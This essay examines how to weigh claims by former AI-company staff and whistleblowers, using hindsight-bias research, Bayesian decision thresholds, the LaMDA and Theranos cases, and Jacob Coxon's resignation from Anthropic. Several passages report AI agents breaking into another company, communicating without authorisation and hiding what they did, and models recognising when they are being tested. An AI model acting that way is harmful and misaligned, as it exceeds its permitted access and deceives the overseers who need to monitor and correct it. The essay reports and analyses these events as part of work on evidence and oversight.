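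How a company treats people when they leave may also affect how much criticism the public hears. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned. The 67 who had had an exit interview were less willing to complain about their former employer, apparently because they felt it had treated them more fairly. Whether people got an interview also depended on how they had resigned, so the interview may not be the cause. If it is, an AI company could have fewer public critics by treating departing staff well, even if it did no more testing.

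Even a sincere reason for leaving may not explain much. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compares exit interviews at a group of hospitals with a study that followed nurses from before any of them resigned. The exit interviews had no comparison group of nurses who stayed. If 60% of the safety researchers who leave a company blame the pressure to launch, but 60% of those who stay feel the same pressure, the pressure doesn't explain why some leave and others don't.

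### After the Hugging Face break-in

Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone who had doubts about the company can now remember them as predictions. Robinson's essay and Coxon's resignation came after the break-in, and NPR notes that the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* did too, so none of these can count as foresight.

Jan Leike's resignation posts of 17 May 2024 record his views at the time. He complained about "shiny products" and listed areas he thought deserved much more of OpenAI's effort, including security, monitoring and societal impact. Someone retelling this today could easily turn it into a warning that OpenAI's agents would get loose.

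Leike deserves credit for saying publicly, two years before the break-in, that OpenAI was neglecting work such as monitoring, but he didn't predict that its agents would attack another company. Monitoring stands out now because two employees reportedly warned executives about it before the break-in. In 2024 it was one item in his list, and if thieves had stolen a model instead, "security" would look like the prediction. Fischhoff's students also weighed details differently depending on the outcome they were told. They rated how much each detail in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.8 among students told that the British had won, and 4.1 among those told that the Gurkhas had.

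Ilya Sutskever made allegations about Altman in a 2023 memo and discussed them again in a 2025 deposition. When he testified that much of what he knew was second-hand, he already knew that the attempt to remove Altman had failed. He may have become better at judging evidence, or the failure may have made his evidence seem weaker to him than it was. Someone who read only the deposition might underestimate how sure he had been in 2023. The screenshots in the memo are as strong as they were then, so a reader should judge the allegations by those.

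Hindsight can be just as unfair to people whose warnings did not come true. An employee who warns of a 20% chance of a serious accident in the next year should still expect no accident four times out of five. Suppose a colleague puts the chance at 2%, and a reader starts out thinking that each is equally likely to be right. A year without an accident should make the reader only 55% confident in the colleague, and five in a row would raise that to 73%. An accident in the first year would make the reader 91% confident in the employee. A year without an accident is even weaker evidence against the warning if the company fixed the problem in response.

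### Checking memories against records

The best check on a memory is a document written at the time of the events, such as an email, memo or dated post. Its exact words matter, because an engineer who asked whether monitoring covered new models, for example, had not predicted a break-in.

It also matters who selected the record, because people looking through their old messages will tend to notice the worries that came true. Fischhoff recounts in *Hindsight bias* how the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in a book about Pearl Harbor, showed that hindsight led people to blame the American naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. Safety staff at an AI company may raise hundreds of concerns a year, and after an accident one of them is likely to fit. If someone makes 30 unrelated predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 79% chance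 that at least one will. A reader should therefore look for predictions that failed.

Some predictions are too vague to prove wrong. In 2024, Kokotajlo said OpenAI was "fairly close" to human-level AI but gave no date, so he could defend the remark for years. A prediction with a deadline, such as "by the end of 2027", would be much easier to check.

What people did at the time can also help show what they believed. A former employee who says they knew a model was unsafe may have asked for a delay, refused to approve the launch or moved to another team. If they recommended the launch instead, they should explain why, although fear of losing their job could be a good explanation.

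Details that became important only later call for caution. According to NPR, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. A former employee may now remember having worried about this. A message from before July that mentions the worry would support the memory. If they mentioned it only after the news reports, they may have picked it up there without realising.

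Records from the time avoid hindsight, but they can be wrong too. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared a university's personnel files with questionnaires from 325 former employees and 568 supervisors. The university's form had room for only one reason for leaving, even when there were several. Campion also warned that employers may record a reason that saves face, such as recording a firing as a resignation.

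### When the record stays inside the company

Departing staff usually lose access to their work email, and confidentiality agreements may forbid them to keep copies. If they can't produce a message, that is only weak evidence that they never sent it. The company still has the archive and can choose what to release.

After dismissing three safety researchers, OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it had shared the memo with staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers went public. If so, the memo wasn't a reply to their posts. But it came six days after the dismissals, so it isn't a contemporaneous record of OpenAI's reasons in the way that managers' messages from September would be.

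A former employee who can't publish a message may still be able to give its date, recipients and general subject. These details make the claim riskier to invent, and a court, regulator or outside evaluator with access to the message would know where to look. A reporter without access can ask colleagues whether they heard the concern at the time, but hindsight can also distort the colleagues' memories, and they may have discussed the events with each other since.

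Some worries are never written down. Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome roughly doubles the odds people assign to it, which suggests a crude correction for these worries of halving the odds that the person remembers. If an engineer recalls thinking there was a 40% chance of a break-in, a reader might assume the original estimate was closer to 25%.

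## The costs of believing too much and of dismissing too fast

Even after allowing for selection, motive, access and hindsight, a reader can seldom be nearly certain whether an account is true, but still has to decide what to do. Acting on a false account can waste a regulator's time and ruin the reputations of people who did nothing wrong, while ignoring a true one can leave a dangerous practice in place for years. In 80% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Where they could tell when it had ended, it had typically lasted about three years.

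### When to act on an account

Let F be the loss from acting on a false account, and M the extra loss from ignoring a true one instead of acting on it. If the account has a probability p of being true, acting on it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it has an expected loss of pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is above F/(F + M).

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer skipped a promised test. A former employee then says it did. Given the employee's job and dates of employment, the regulator thinks the employee would be three times as likely to make this allegation if it were true as if it were false. The odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If the employee also has a reason to make things up, the regulator might cut the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5, which gives a 14% chance.

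The regulator can compare these probabilities with the thresholds for two possible measures. Asking the developer for its test log imposes a small burden. If F is 1 and M is 9, the threshold for asking is 10%. Forcing the developer to delay its next launch imposes a much larger burden. If delaying a properly tested model would be as bad as allowing the launch of an untested one, F equals M and the threshold for a delay is 50%.

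| What the regulator does with the allegation | Likelihood ratio | Probability | Ask for the log? | Delay the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses it | 1 | 10% | Could go either way | No |
| Discounts it for motive | 1.5 | 14% | Yes | No |
| Weighs it without a discount | 3 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Believes it too readily | 30 | 77% | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the regulator's decisions depends on whether the employee's motive justifies a discount. The log matters much more. Suppose 90% of developers that ran the test could produce a convincing log, and 5% of those that skipped it could. If the developer produces the log, the probability that it skipped the test falls from 14% to below 1%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 61%, which would justify a delay.

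The regulator should also consider the harm to the employee, since a request for one log may reveal who talked. Asking for the logs of every launch that year would make the employee harder to identify.

When the possible harm is enormous, the rule can justify acting before anyone makes an allegation. If M were 999 and F were 1, the threshold would be 0.1%, far below the 10% probability that existed before anyone spoke. A worthless allegation would not change that probability, so it would not be the reason to act. A regulator with such a low threshold should routinely inspect every developer's logs, without waiting for someone to resign.

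### How an account gets too much credit

People can overrate an account by treating a vivid story as typical. A former employee might describe a manager shouting at a tester until the tester approved a launch. Readers will remember the scene and may assume the company usually works this way, but the story is evidence mainly about that launch.

They can also mistake sincerity for accuracy, especially if the speaker gave up money to speak.

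The third mistake is to count linked witnesses as independent. If three former employees separately allege that the developer skipped the test, each with a likelihood ratio of three, the combined ratio is 27 and the regulator's estimate rises from 10% to 75%. If two of them heard about the skipped test from the third, the estimate should rise only to 25%. A regulator could therefore end up almost as overconfident as the one in the table's last row without overrating anyone's honesty.

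Norman, Rose and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on how company directors respond to anonymous allegations. The directors found a single allegation equally credible whether it came through social media or an internal reporting channel. Further supporting allegations increased their belief more when the allegations came through the internal channel. This is reasonable if people on social media are more likely to repeat each other, although the directors may have had other reasons.

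### Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, with experiences and feelings of its own. His group had been testing chatbots based on LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic output, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. He transcribed nine conversations between the model and Google researchers and submitted an argument that it was sentient. In one conversation, the chatbot's replies described it as a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off.

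Google put Lemoine on leave in early June for breaching confidentiality. He had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the US House of Representatives. Google dismissed him in July, citing violations of its employment and data security policies. Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024) instead attributes the dismissal to his claim.

Lemoine would do well on most checks of a witness's credibility. He had no obvious grievance when he formed his view. He had used the model at length when the public couldn't, he kept transcripts, and he risked a well-paid job. These facts are good evidence that LaMDA produced the replies he published, but very weak evidence that it was sentient.

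Whether LaMDA's replies are evidence of sentience depends on how likely they would be if it felt nothing. ZDNet's *Sentient?* quotes Google's own paper on the model, which says that LaMDA learns by "imitating human performance in conversation". People say that they are people and that they are afraid of dying, so a good imitation of their conversation would include the same claims.

Lemoine's questions were also leading. Early in the published interview, he told LaMDA he was assuming that "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient" and asked whether that was true. The reply began "Absolutely". If a model with feelings would agree 99% of the time and one without them 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so the agreement should hardly change anyone's mind. That June the writer Janelle Shane interviewed a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3, as if it were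 a squirrel, and it answered as a squirrel.

Nine transcripts were not much better evidence than one, because they all came from the same model. If it tended to go along with whatever a questioner assumed, it could have done so in all nine. Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, explained that he and a colleague had made the published interview by joining several chats together and had edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's responses. Leaving the responses alone was honest, but a model's response depends on the exact prompt, so where a prompt had been edited, readers couldn't tell which wording had produced the response.

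Lemoine stated the basis of his belief more openly than many headlines did. He wrote that nobody could yet say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, and in a tweet reproduced by Dazed, he said his opinions on the matter were based on his religious beliefs. A reader who doesn't share those beliefs has no reason to adopt his conclusion, however much he sacrificed for it. But the weakness of his evidence doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing, since there is no agreed test for sentience.

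In the same tweet, Lemoine also claimed that Google "wouldn't let us build" a scientific framework for deciding such questions. He was well placed to know whether managers had turned down a proposal, and emails could confirm it. Anyone who dismissed his whole account because of the word "sentient" would have missed this evidence about the company.

### Theranos and its former laboratory staff

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, promised to run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined in 2013, soon after university, and left in April 2014. They had come to doubt the accuracy of the company's own testing machine, the Edison.

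Shultz later told The Wall Street Journal about a report stating that a test for a sexually transmitted disease detected 95% of infections. In the two sets of experiments behind the report, the test had detected 65% and 80%. He emailed his concerns to Holmes. Sunny Balwani, the company's president, replied by belittling Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science, and Shultz resigned.

Both were easy to dismiss. Each had held a junior job at Theranos for less than a year. Neither had designed the Edison or attended board meetings, and Shultz had left after a quarrel with the president.

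They were among the confidential sources for an investigation the Journal published in October 2015. CNN (2015) reported that the newspaper spoke to four former employees who doubted the technology. The investigation found that Theranos ran 15 of its 240 tests on its own equipment. For another 60, the company used standard machines and reportedly diluted the samples, which raised further doubts about accuracy.

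BioSpace's *Theranos Continues to Battle Wall Street Journal Critics* describes internal emails showing that the Edison and standard machines had given different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. After laboratory staff showed Balwani the results, he reportedly told them to stop using the Edison for these checks and send the government only the other machines' results.

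Theranos called the article "baseless", blamed "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees" and competitors, and said the sources "were never in a position to understand" its technology (Fortune, 2015). It treated the former employees' resentment as if it disproved their claims, and dismissed what they had seen because they hadn't seen everything. Laboratory staff don't need to know how a machine works to notice that it gives different results from another machine on the same blood. Their feelings about Theranos also couldn't have changed emails that already existed.

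Business Insider's *Theranos calls explosive WSJ story questioning its technology 'baseless' and 'erroneous'* printed Theranos's full statement, in which the company said it had given the reporter more than 1,000 pages of statements and documents. The number of pages is not evidence of accuracy. One page comparing the Edison's results with a standard machine's on the same samples, checked by an outsider, would have been more useful.

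Some of the hesitation was reasonable. Fortune fairly described the article's examples of unreliable tests as anecdotal. It also noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had approved one of the company's tests and appeared to have accepted the basic validity of the technology, at least for that test. But Theranos was seeking approval for some 130 tests, and the approval of one was little evidence of whether the others were reliable.

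In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. Its inspectors visited that autumn and in January 2016 told Theranos that problems at its California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company later voided two years of Edison results. In 2022 one jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and another convicted Balwani of defrauding investors and patients.

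Shultz and Cheung had seen only part of this. They could describe how the tests performed, but prosecutors needed other witnesses and documents to show what Holmes had told investors, and the jury acquitted her of defrauding patients. But in 2015, regulators could send inspectors without first deciding whether Holmes was a criminal. An inspection would do little harm if the staff were wrong, but if they were right and nobody inspected, patients could receive the wrong treatment.

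Theranos is famous because its critics were right. A company that correctly dismisses a mistaken former employee rarely becomes the subject of a book, so this case can't show how often critical former employees are right. It does show that the company's reply was a poor reason to ignore its critics.

### Experiments on motive and belief

Replies like Theranos's may persuade people even when they are poor arguments. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 American adults a series of unfamiliar or invented scientific claims. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. A sentence attacking the research or the researcher followed some of the claims. Participants then rated each claim on a six-point scale.

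| Attack | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher had a financial interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher had faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The researcher's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Mentioning a financial interest reduced support about as much as pointing out a flaw in the study. The differences between the first three attacks were too small to be reliable, and neither attack on the researcher's competence had a clear effect. If people judge former employees in the same way, calling one "disgruntled" would damage their credibility more than calling them "inexperienced", although inexperience is often the better reason for doubt.

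The experiment suggests that a company can make people less likely to believe an accusation by attacking the accuser's motives, without producing any evidence about the accusation. It doesn't show that participants were too skeptical, because they couldn't check the claims themselves and it is reasonable to trust an accuser somewhat less when they have a financial interest.

van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, found a weaker effect. Their participants read short news articles in which one expert made a scientific claim and another disputed it. Some of the critics had a vested interest, such as working for a company that made weight-loss pills. Students believed the original claim slightly more when the critic had such an interest, rating it 6.06 out of 10 instead of 5.67. In two samples from outside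 the university, the interest made no detectable difference to belief in the claim.

The last of these samples, 105 Australians, also rated the critics. They trusted critics with a vested interest less than the others, at 3.96 out of 10 compared with 4.95, but this didn't carry over to their view of the disputed claim. They may have deliberately judged the argument separately from the person, as a careful reader should, or they may simply not have connected the two.

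The results of the two sets of experiments may differ because Barnes and colleagues stated the financial interest in a separate sentence, whereas van Antwerpen and colleagues included it in the critic's job description, where it was easier to miss. Barnes and colleagues also assigned the interest to the person making the claim, while van Antwerpen and colleagues assigned it to the person disputing it. Former AI staff often both make claims about a company and dispute what it says about itself.

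Neither team studied whistleblowers, but *Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022) did. It varied whether a whistleblower seemed altruistic or selfish and whether they had taken part in the wrongdoing. Members of American student fraternities and sororities found the altruistic whistleblower more credible, but the study's summary reports no such effect among university alumni. Both groups found an innocent whistleblower more credible than a complicit one. Trusting the innocent one more may be a mistake when the question is what happened, because someone who helped skip a safety test knows more about it than a colleague who only heard about it.

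### The case for general distrust

Some people would rather have a general rule than judge each account separately. Those who favour distrust can point out that critics are unrepresentative of staff, because only certain kinds of people leave and speak out. They can also say that a company may be unable to defend itself without revealing secrets, and that believing accusers too easily encourages more false accusations.

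Experimental evidence supports the worry about false accusations. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had people play employers, employees and prosecutors for money. Employers chose whether to break a rule, employees whether to report them, and prosecutors whether to investigate. Employers also gained by dismissing less productive employees. One version of the game gave employees no protection from dismissal, while another protected anyone who filed a report, whether or not it was true.

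Protection encouraged both true and false reports. When the employer had done nothing wrong, the share of less productive employees who filed a report rose from 23% to 81%. As a result, the share of all reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. The share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 93% to 65%, and employers broke the rule no less often than before.

The prosecutors' caution fits the decision rule. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer and 10 for failing to investigate a guilty one, so investigating was worthwhile for them only if the chance of guilt was above 20/(20 + 10), or 67%. Only reports made without protection were above that threshold. But a guilty employer also harmed a third person, who lost 20 more points if the prosecutor didn't investigate. Prosecutors who valued that person's points at a little over a fifth of their own should still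 have investigated when the chance of guilt was 58%. Those who shared more money in a separate game did investigate more of the protected reports.

These results are a good reason not to believe every report, but they don't justify ignoring all reports. Even when protection gave employees a strong reason to lie, the employer had broken the rule in 58% of the cases with a report, compared with 18% of those without one. People who have already left an AI company also have less reason to lie, because they no longer have a job there to protect. A public accusation might still help those who expect a lawsuit or want to explain a dismissal.

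Mechtenberg and colleagues also cite figures from the US Department of Labor, which dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. These cases are about whether an employer retaliated, so the dismissal rate does not measure how often whistleblowers were wrong about their employers. A worker can be right about a safety problem but unable to prove retaliation.

### The case for general trust

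People who favor trusting insiders in general argue that employees often see wrongdoing before anyone else can and have much to lose by reporting it. Richter and Kusner expect staff and contractors to be the first to notice many of the risks from advanced AI. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 corporate frauds and found that employees uncovered 17%, more than the auditors or the main financial regulator did. Beri and Baker found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing.

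Even a selfish motive may do less harm than expected. Under the US False Claims Act, people who sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep part of any money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied court decisions that increased these rewards. People then filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless claims, that share would probably have fallen. The decision to join reflects only the opinion of the government's lawyers, but they had no obvious reason to favor people who stood to earn more.

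None of this shows how often accusations by former staff are true. Both the fraud study and Beri and Baker's study left out accusers who were wrong. Government lawyers screened the False Claims Act suits, a check that posts on X don't go through.

Mechtenberg and colleagues also tried a version of the game in which a report protected an employee only if an investigation proved it true. Less productive employees still reported 92% of real violations, compared with 97% when any report would protect them, but they accused innocent employers 19% of the time instead of 81%. Prosecutors investigated 79% of the reports, up from 65%. Investigations in the game always revealed the truth immediately. At an AI company, an investigation could take months, and the employee might have no protection in the meantime.

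## A worked assessment: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He also said he was leaving the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

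The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, an essay on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic about 1 million.

Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior and better-credentialed people had given much the same warning as Coxon. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, compared those earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground and thought that events such as the Hugging Face break-in had since dried the ground out. On paddo's theory, the thread spread because Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with it. Both may explain why the warning reached so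 many people, but neither is a reason to give Coxon's word more weight than Sharma's.

### What Coxon claimed

In the thread, Coxon reported very little that he had witnessed himself. Most of his claims are about what other people think and what AI will do.

In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". He may have heard these conversations himself, but he named no speaker and gave no date.

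Coxon also judged his colleagues' attitudes. Nolan quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

He forecast that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a moral judgment. He also made two recommendations, which paddo quotes: reducing the danger might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and the final stage of the race should not begin in "a private company's Slack".

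The next day Coxon told Axios, from his own experience, that models detect when someone is testing them and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Coxon's complaint was that both companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under. Stanciuc pointed out that Coxon never called that work fake. Coxon also doesn't appear to have named a test that either company skipped or a promise it broke, so the thread is mostly a general warning.

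### The beliefs Coxon brought with him

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked at AI companies, and took those jobs to change the companies from inside. In the most popular version of the story, by contrast, a programmer took a fresh look at his own work and was horrified. Goertzel writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", and in 2022 received $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and a major funder of effective altruism.

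Some of these claims are much better supported than others. The fellowship should be easy to check, since Newspeak House must know who its fellows were. The scholarship programme existed, but the evidence for Coxon's award is second-hand, and the award is unconfirmed until someone produces the foundation's filing. Goertzel relies on a reading of the filings by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

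Goertzel also mentions reports that Newspeak House took money from two effective altruist funds, but a grant to a college is very weak evidence of what one of its fellows believed. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the funding doesn't obviously explain an attack on the company. The claim about why Coxon joined the industry is the weakest, because Goertzel infers it largely from career advice that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation, gave to young people in general.

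If Coxon did arrive with these fears, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he found at Anthropic. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is careless. A researcher who had never worried about AI might quit with a public warning 5% of the time at a careless company and 1% of the time at a careful one. Their warning should raise the reader's estimate to 68%. A researcher who was already frightened might do so 20% of the time at a careless company and 10% at a careful one, so their warning should raise the estimate only to 46%. It is still some evidence, because even a frightened person has to decide to leave.

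Coxon had been willing to spend three years making models more capable, so something must have changed for him. He told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models getting harder to monitor and the pressure to win. Someone who had worried about AI for five years could honestly say that. In his opening post, Coxon gives his employment history but not when he started to worry, so an earlier fellowship would contradict the press's account of him more than his own.

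Goertzel has a stake in this too, since he builds advanced AI and benefits if the public blames fear of it on an ideology. His stake doesn't affect whether Coxon was at Newspeak House in 2021. Goertzel also conceded that Coxon is a capable researcher whose fears seem heartfelt, neither of which helped the essay's argument.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

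Hubinger is the best source on his own fears, and he spoke shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, when staff had strong financial reasons to keep such fears private. The replies therefore make it almost certain that some senior people at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described, but they don't establish how many. Lambert thinks a substantial group of staff at the leading companies have similar views, but isn't sure that they are a majority. Marks's remark about seniority is an impression of other people's opinions, and it would take a survey to confirm it.

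Coxon and Hubinger were also talking about different periods. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" covers a little over four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" covers ten. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Axios nevertheless opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans this decade, and paddo attaches the same deadline to Hubinger's figure.

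The figure is a personal estimate. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about humanity losing control of AI, the typical respondent gave 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one, so such estimates seem to depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

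Hubinger also wrote in his reply that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to get one. Because he leads that work, his statement is far better evidence about its state than anything in Coxon's thread, and it came from someone who stayed at Anthropic. He also said he believed the company was trying its best. A person can think that and still find the company irresponsible, but Hubinger did not say so, and readers who saw "Jacob is correct" could easily assume that he had endorsed the whole thread.

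Marks said companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors and because they face commercial pressure. When Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in the thread, he gave the first reason but not the second.

None of the three Anthropic researchers could say much about OpenAI. The best-known reply from OpenAI came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution". According to paddo's essay, two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said, in a personal capacity, that AI companies should slow down. If anything, these replies are slight evidence against Coxon's claim that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, though three people are a tiny part of the company's workforce.

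Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 13 September. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN, as quoted by paddo. The day before, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised two of Coxon's concerns, the Hugging Face attack and AI that speeds up its own development, "including at Anthropic". But Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

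Amodei's agreement adds little to what readers already knew about the danger or his opinion of it. He and Sam Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Agreeing was also better publicity than arguing when more than 100 million people were alarmed. His response is more useful for showing that he and Coxon largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a company that recognizes it should keep building AI.

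### Money, publicity and the next job

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up its valuation. The size of the grant isn't public, but a grant worth $1.2 million over four years, for example, would have given him $150,000 in shares at the six-month mark. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which would make its shares much easier to sell.

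Critics have disputed how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Some say six weeks, and paddo, citing the Daily Caller, says he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most. The saved copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures from 28 July, six weeks before he resigned, lists him as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks is possible only if he added his signature around his first day. Anthropic could settle this by confirming his start date. Whichever date is right, he left before vesting, but a July start would make the sacrifice less striking, since he would have had to work about four more months for the same shares.

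Leaving at that point is fairly good evidence that Coxon was sincere. The evidence is weaker than Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, because Kokotajlo stated what share of his family's wealth was at risk and Coxon has not.

Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which could give him a motive to damage Anthropic, a rival that was about to go public. But he criticised OpenAI more harshly, saying its staff had failed to grasp the stakes, and he proposed a ban that would hurt both companies. His remaining shares therefore make his claims about OpenAI slightly more credible, though a reader would still want to know how many he has and when he can sell them.

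He may have more to gain from his next job. In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted, he said he was inspired by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do work "in that vein", telling people what the world will look like. A thread with 169 million views helps that sort of career a great deal. It also gives him a reason not to soften his forecasts, so his statements in 2027 will deserve a little more caution in this respect than those he made on the day he resigned.

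Coxon arranged some of the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety groups about his plans beforehand and asked them to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal practice, and doubts that anyone, including Coxon, expected such a response.

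The planning is weak evidence of whether the claims are accurate, because people want coverage whether their story is true or false. It does affect how to count supporters, since people who knew about the thread in advance and had agreed to promote it are not independent witnesses, and their quick support doesn't show that they had checked anything. There is no sign that Hubinger or Marks were part of such an arrangement, and their replies are valuable mainly for what the two disclosed about themselves.

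### What a pretraining researcher could see

Coxon worked on pretraining for roughly two years and eight months at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. Someone in that job sees how quickly models are improving, often before the public does, but would not normally run the safety tests, decide on a launch or hear the board discuss one. In four months at Anthropic, he would have had little time even to learn which teams to ask about these matters.

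Coxon was in a good position to say that models recognize when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Thousands of colleagues use the same models and could contradict him, and test transcripts would show how often models recognize a test.

His experience also gives some support to his forecast of what AI will be able to do. OpenAI's agents had already hacked another company, and on the day he resigned OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. That result makes it harder to dismiss the idea that AI could transform a field overnight. But "hack anything" is a much larger claim than either event supports.

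The step from very capable AI to human extinction needs further assumptions. Much of the fear rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Lambert argues that people and budgets will still slow this process, and that models remain weak in areas such as intuition and creativity. Lambert considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but takes the risk of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

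Lambert also thinks that many staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy". If that is true, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks may have absorbed their shared opinion from their surroundings, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. But Lambert relies on the impressions of friends who work elsewhere, and acknowledges that these insiders have repeatedly been right about AI's progress. Neither side has enough evidence for its forecast to be more than an informed opinion.

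His position matters most for the sentence that made headlines, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic do anything irresponsible, although readers could reasonably take the sentence to mean that he had seen both companies do so. He was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. At least for Anthropic, the sentence therefore rests on his argument that the company is building the technology even though the danger is enormous and nobody has a plan for it.

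A reader can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Hubinger seems to accept them, and he went on working at Anthropic. Continuing might be the responsible choice if stopping would only hand the lead to a more reckless company, but it might not be if Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to go faster. Three years of pretraining research would have given Coxon little special knowledge of how OpenAI's executives or a Chinese developer would respond to a pause.

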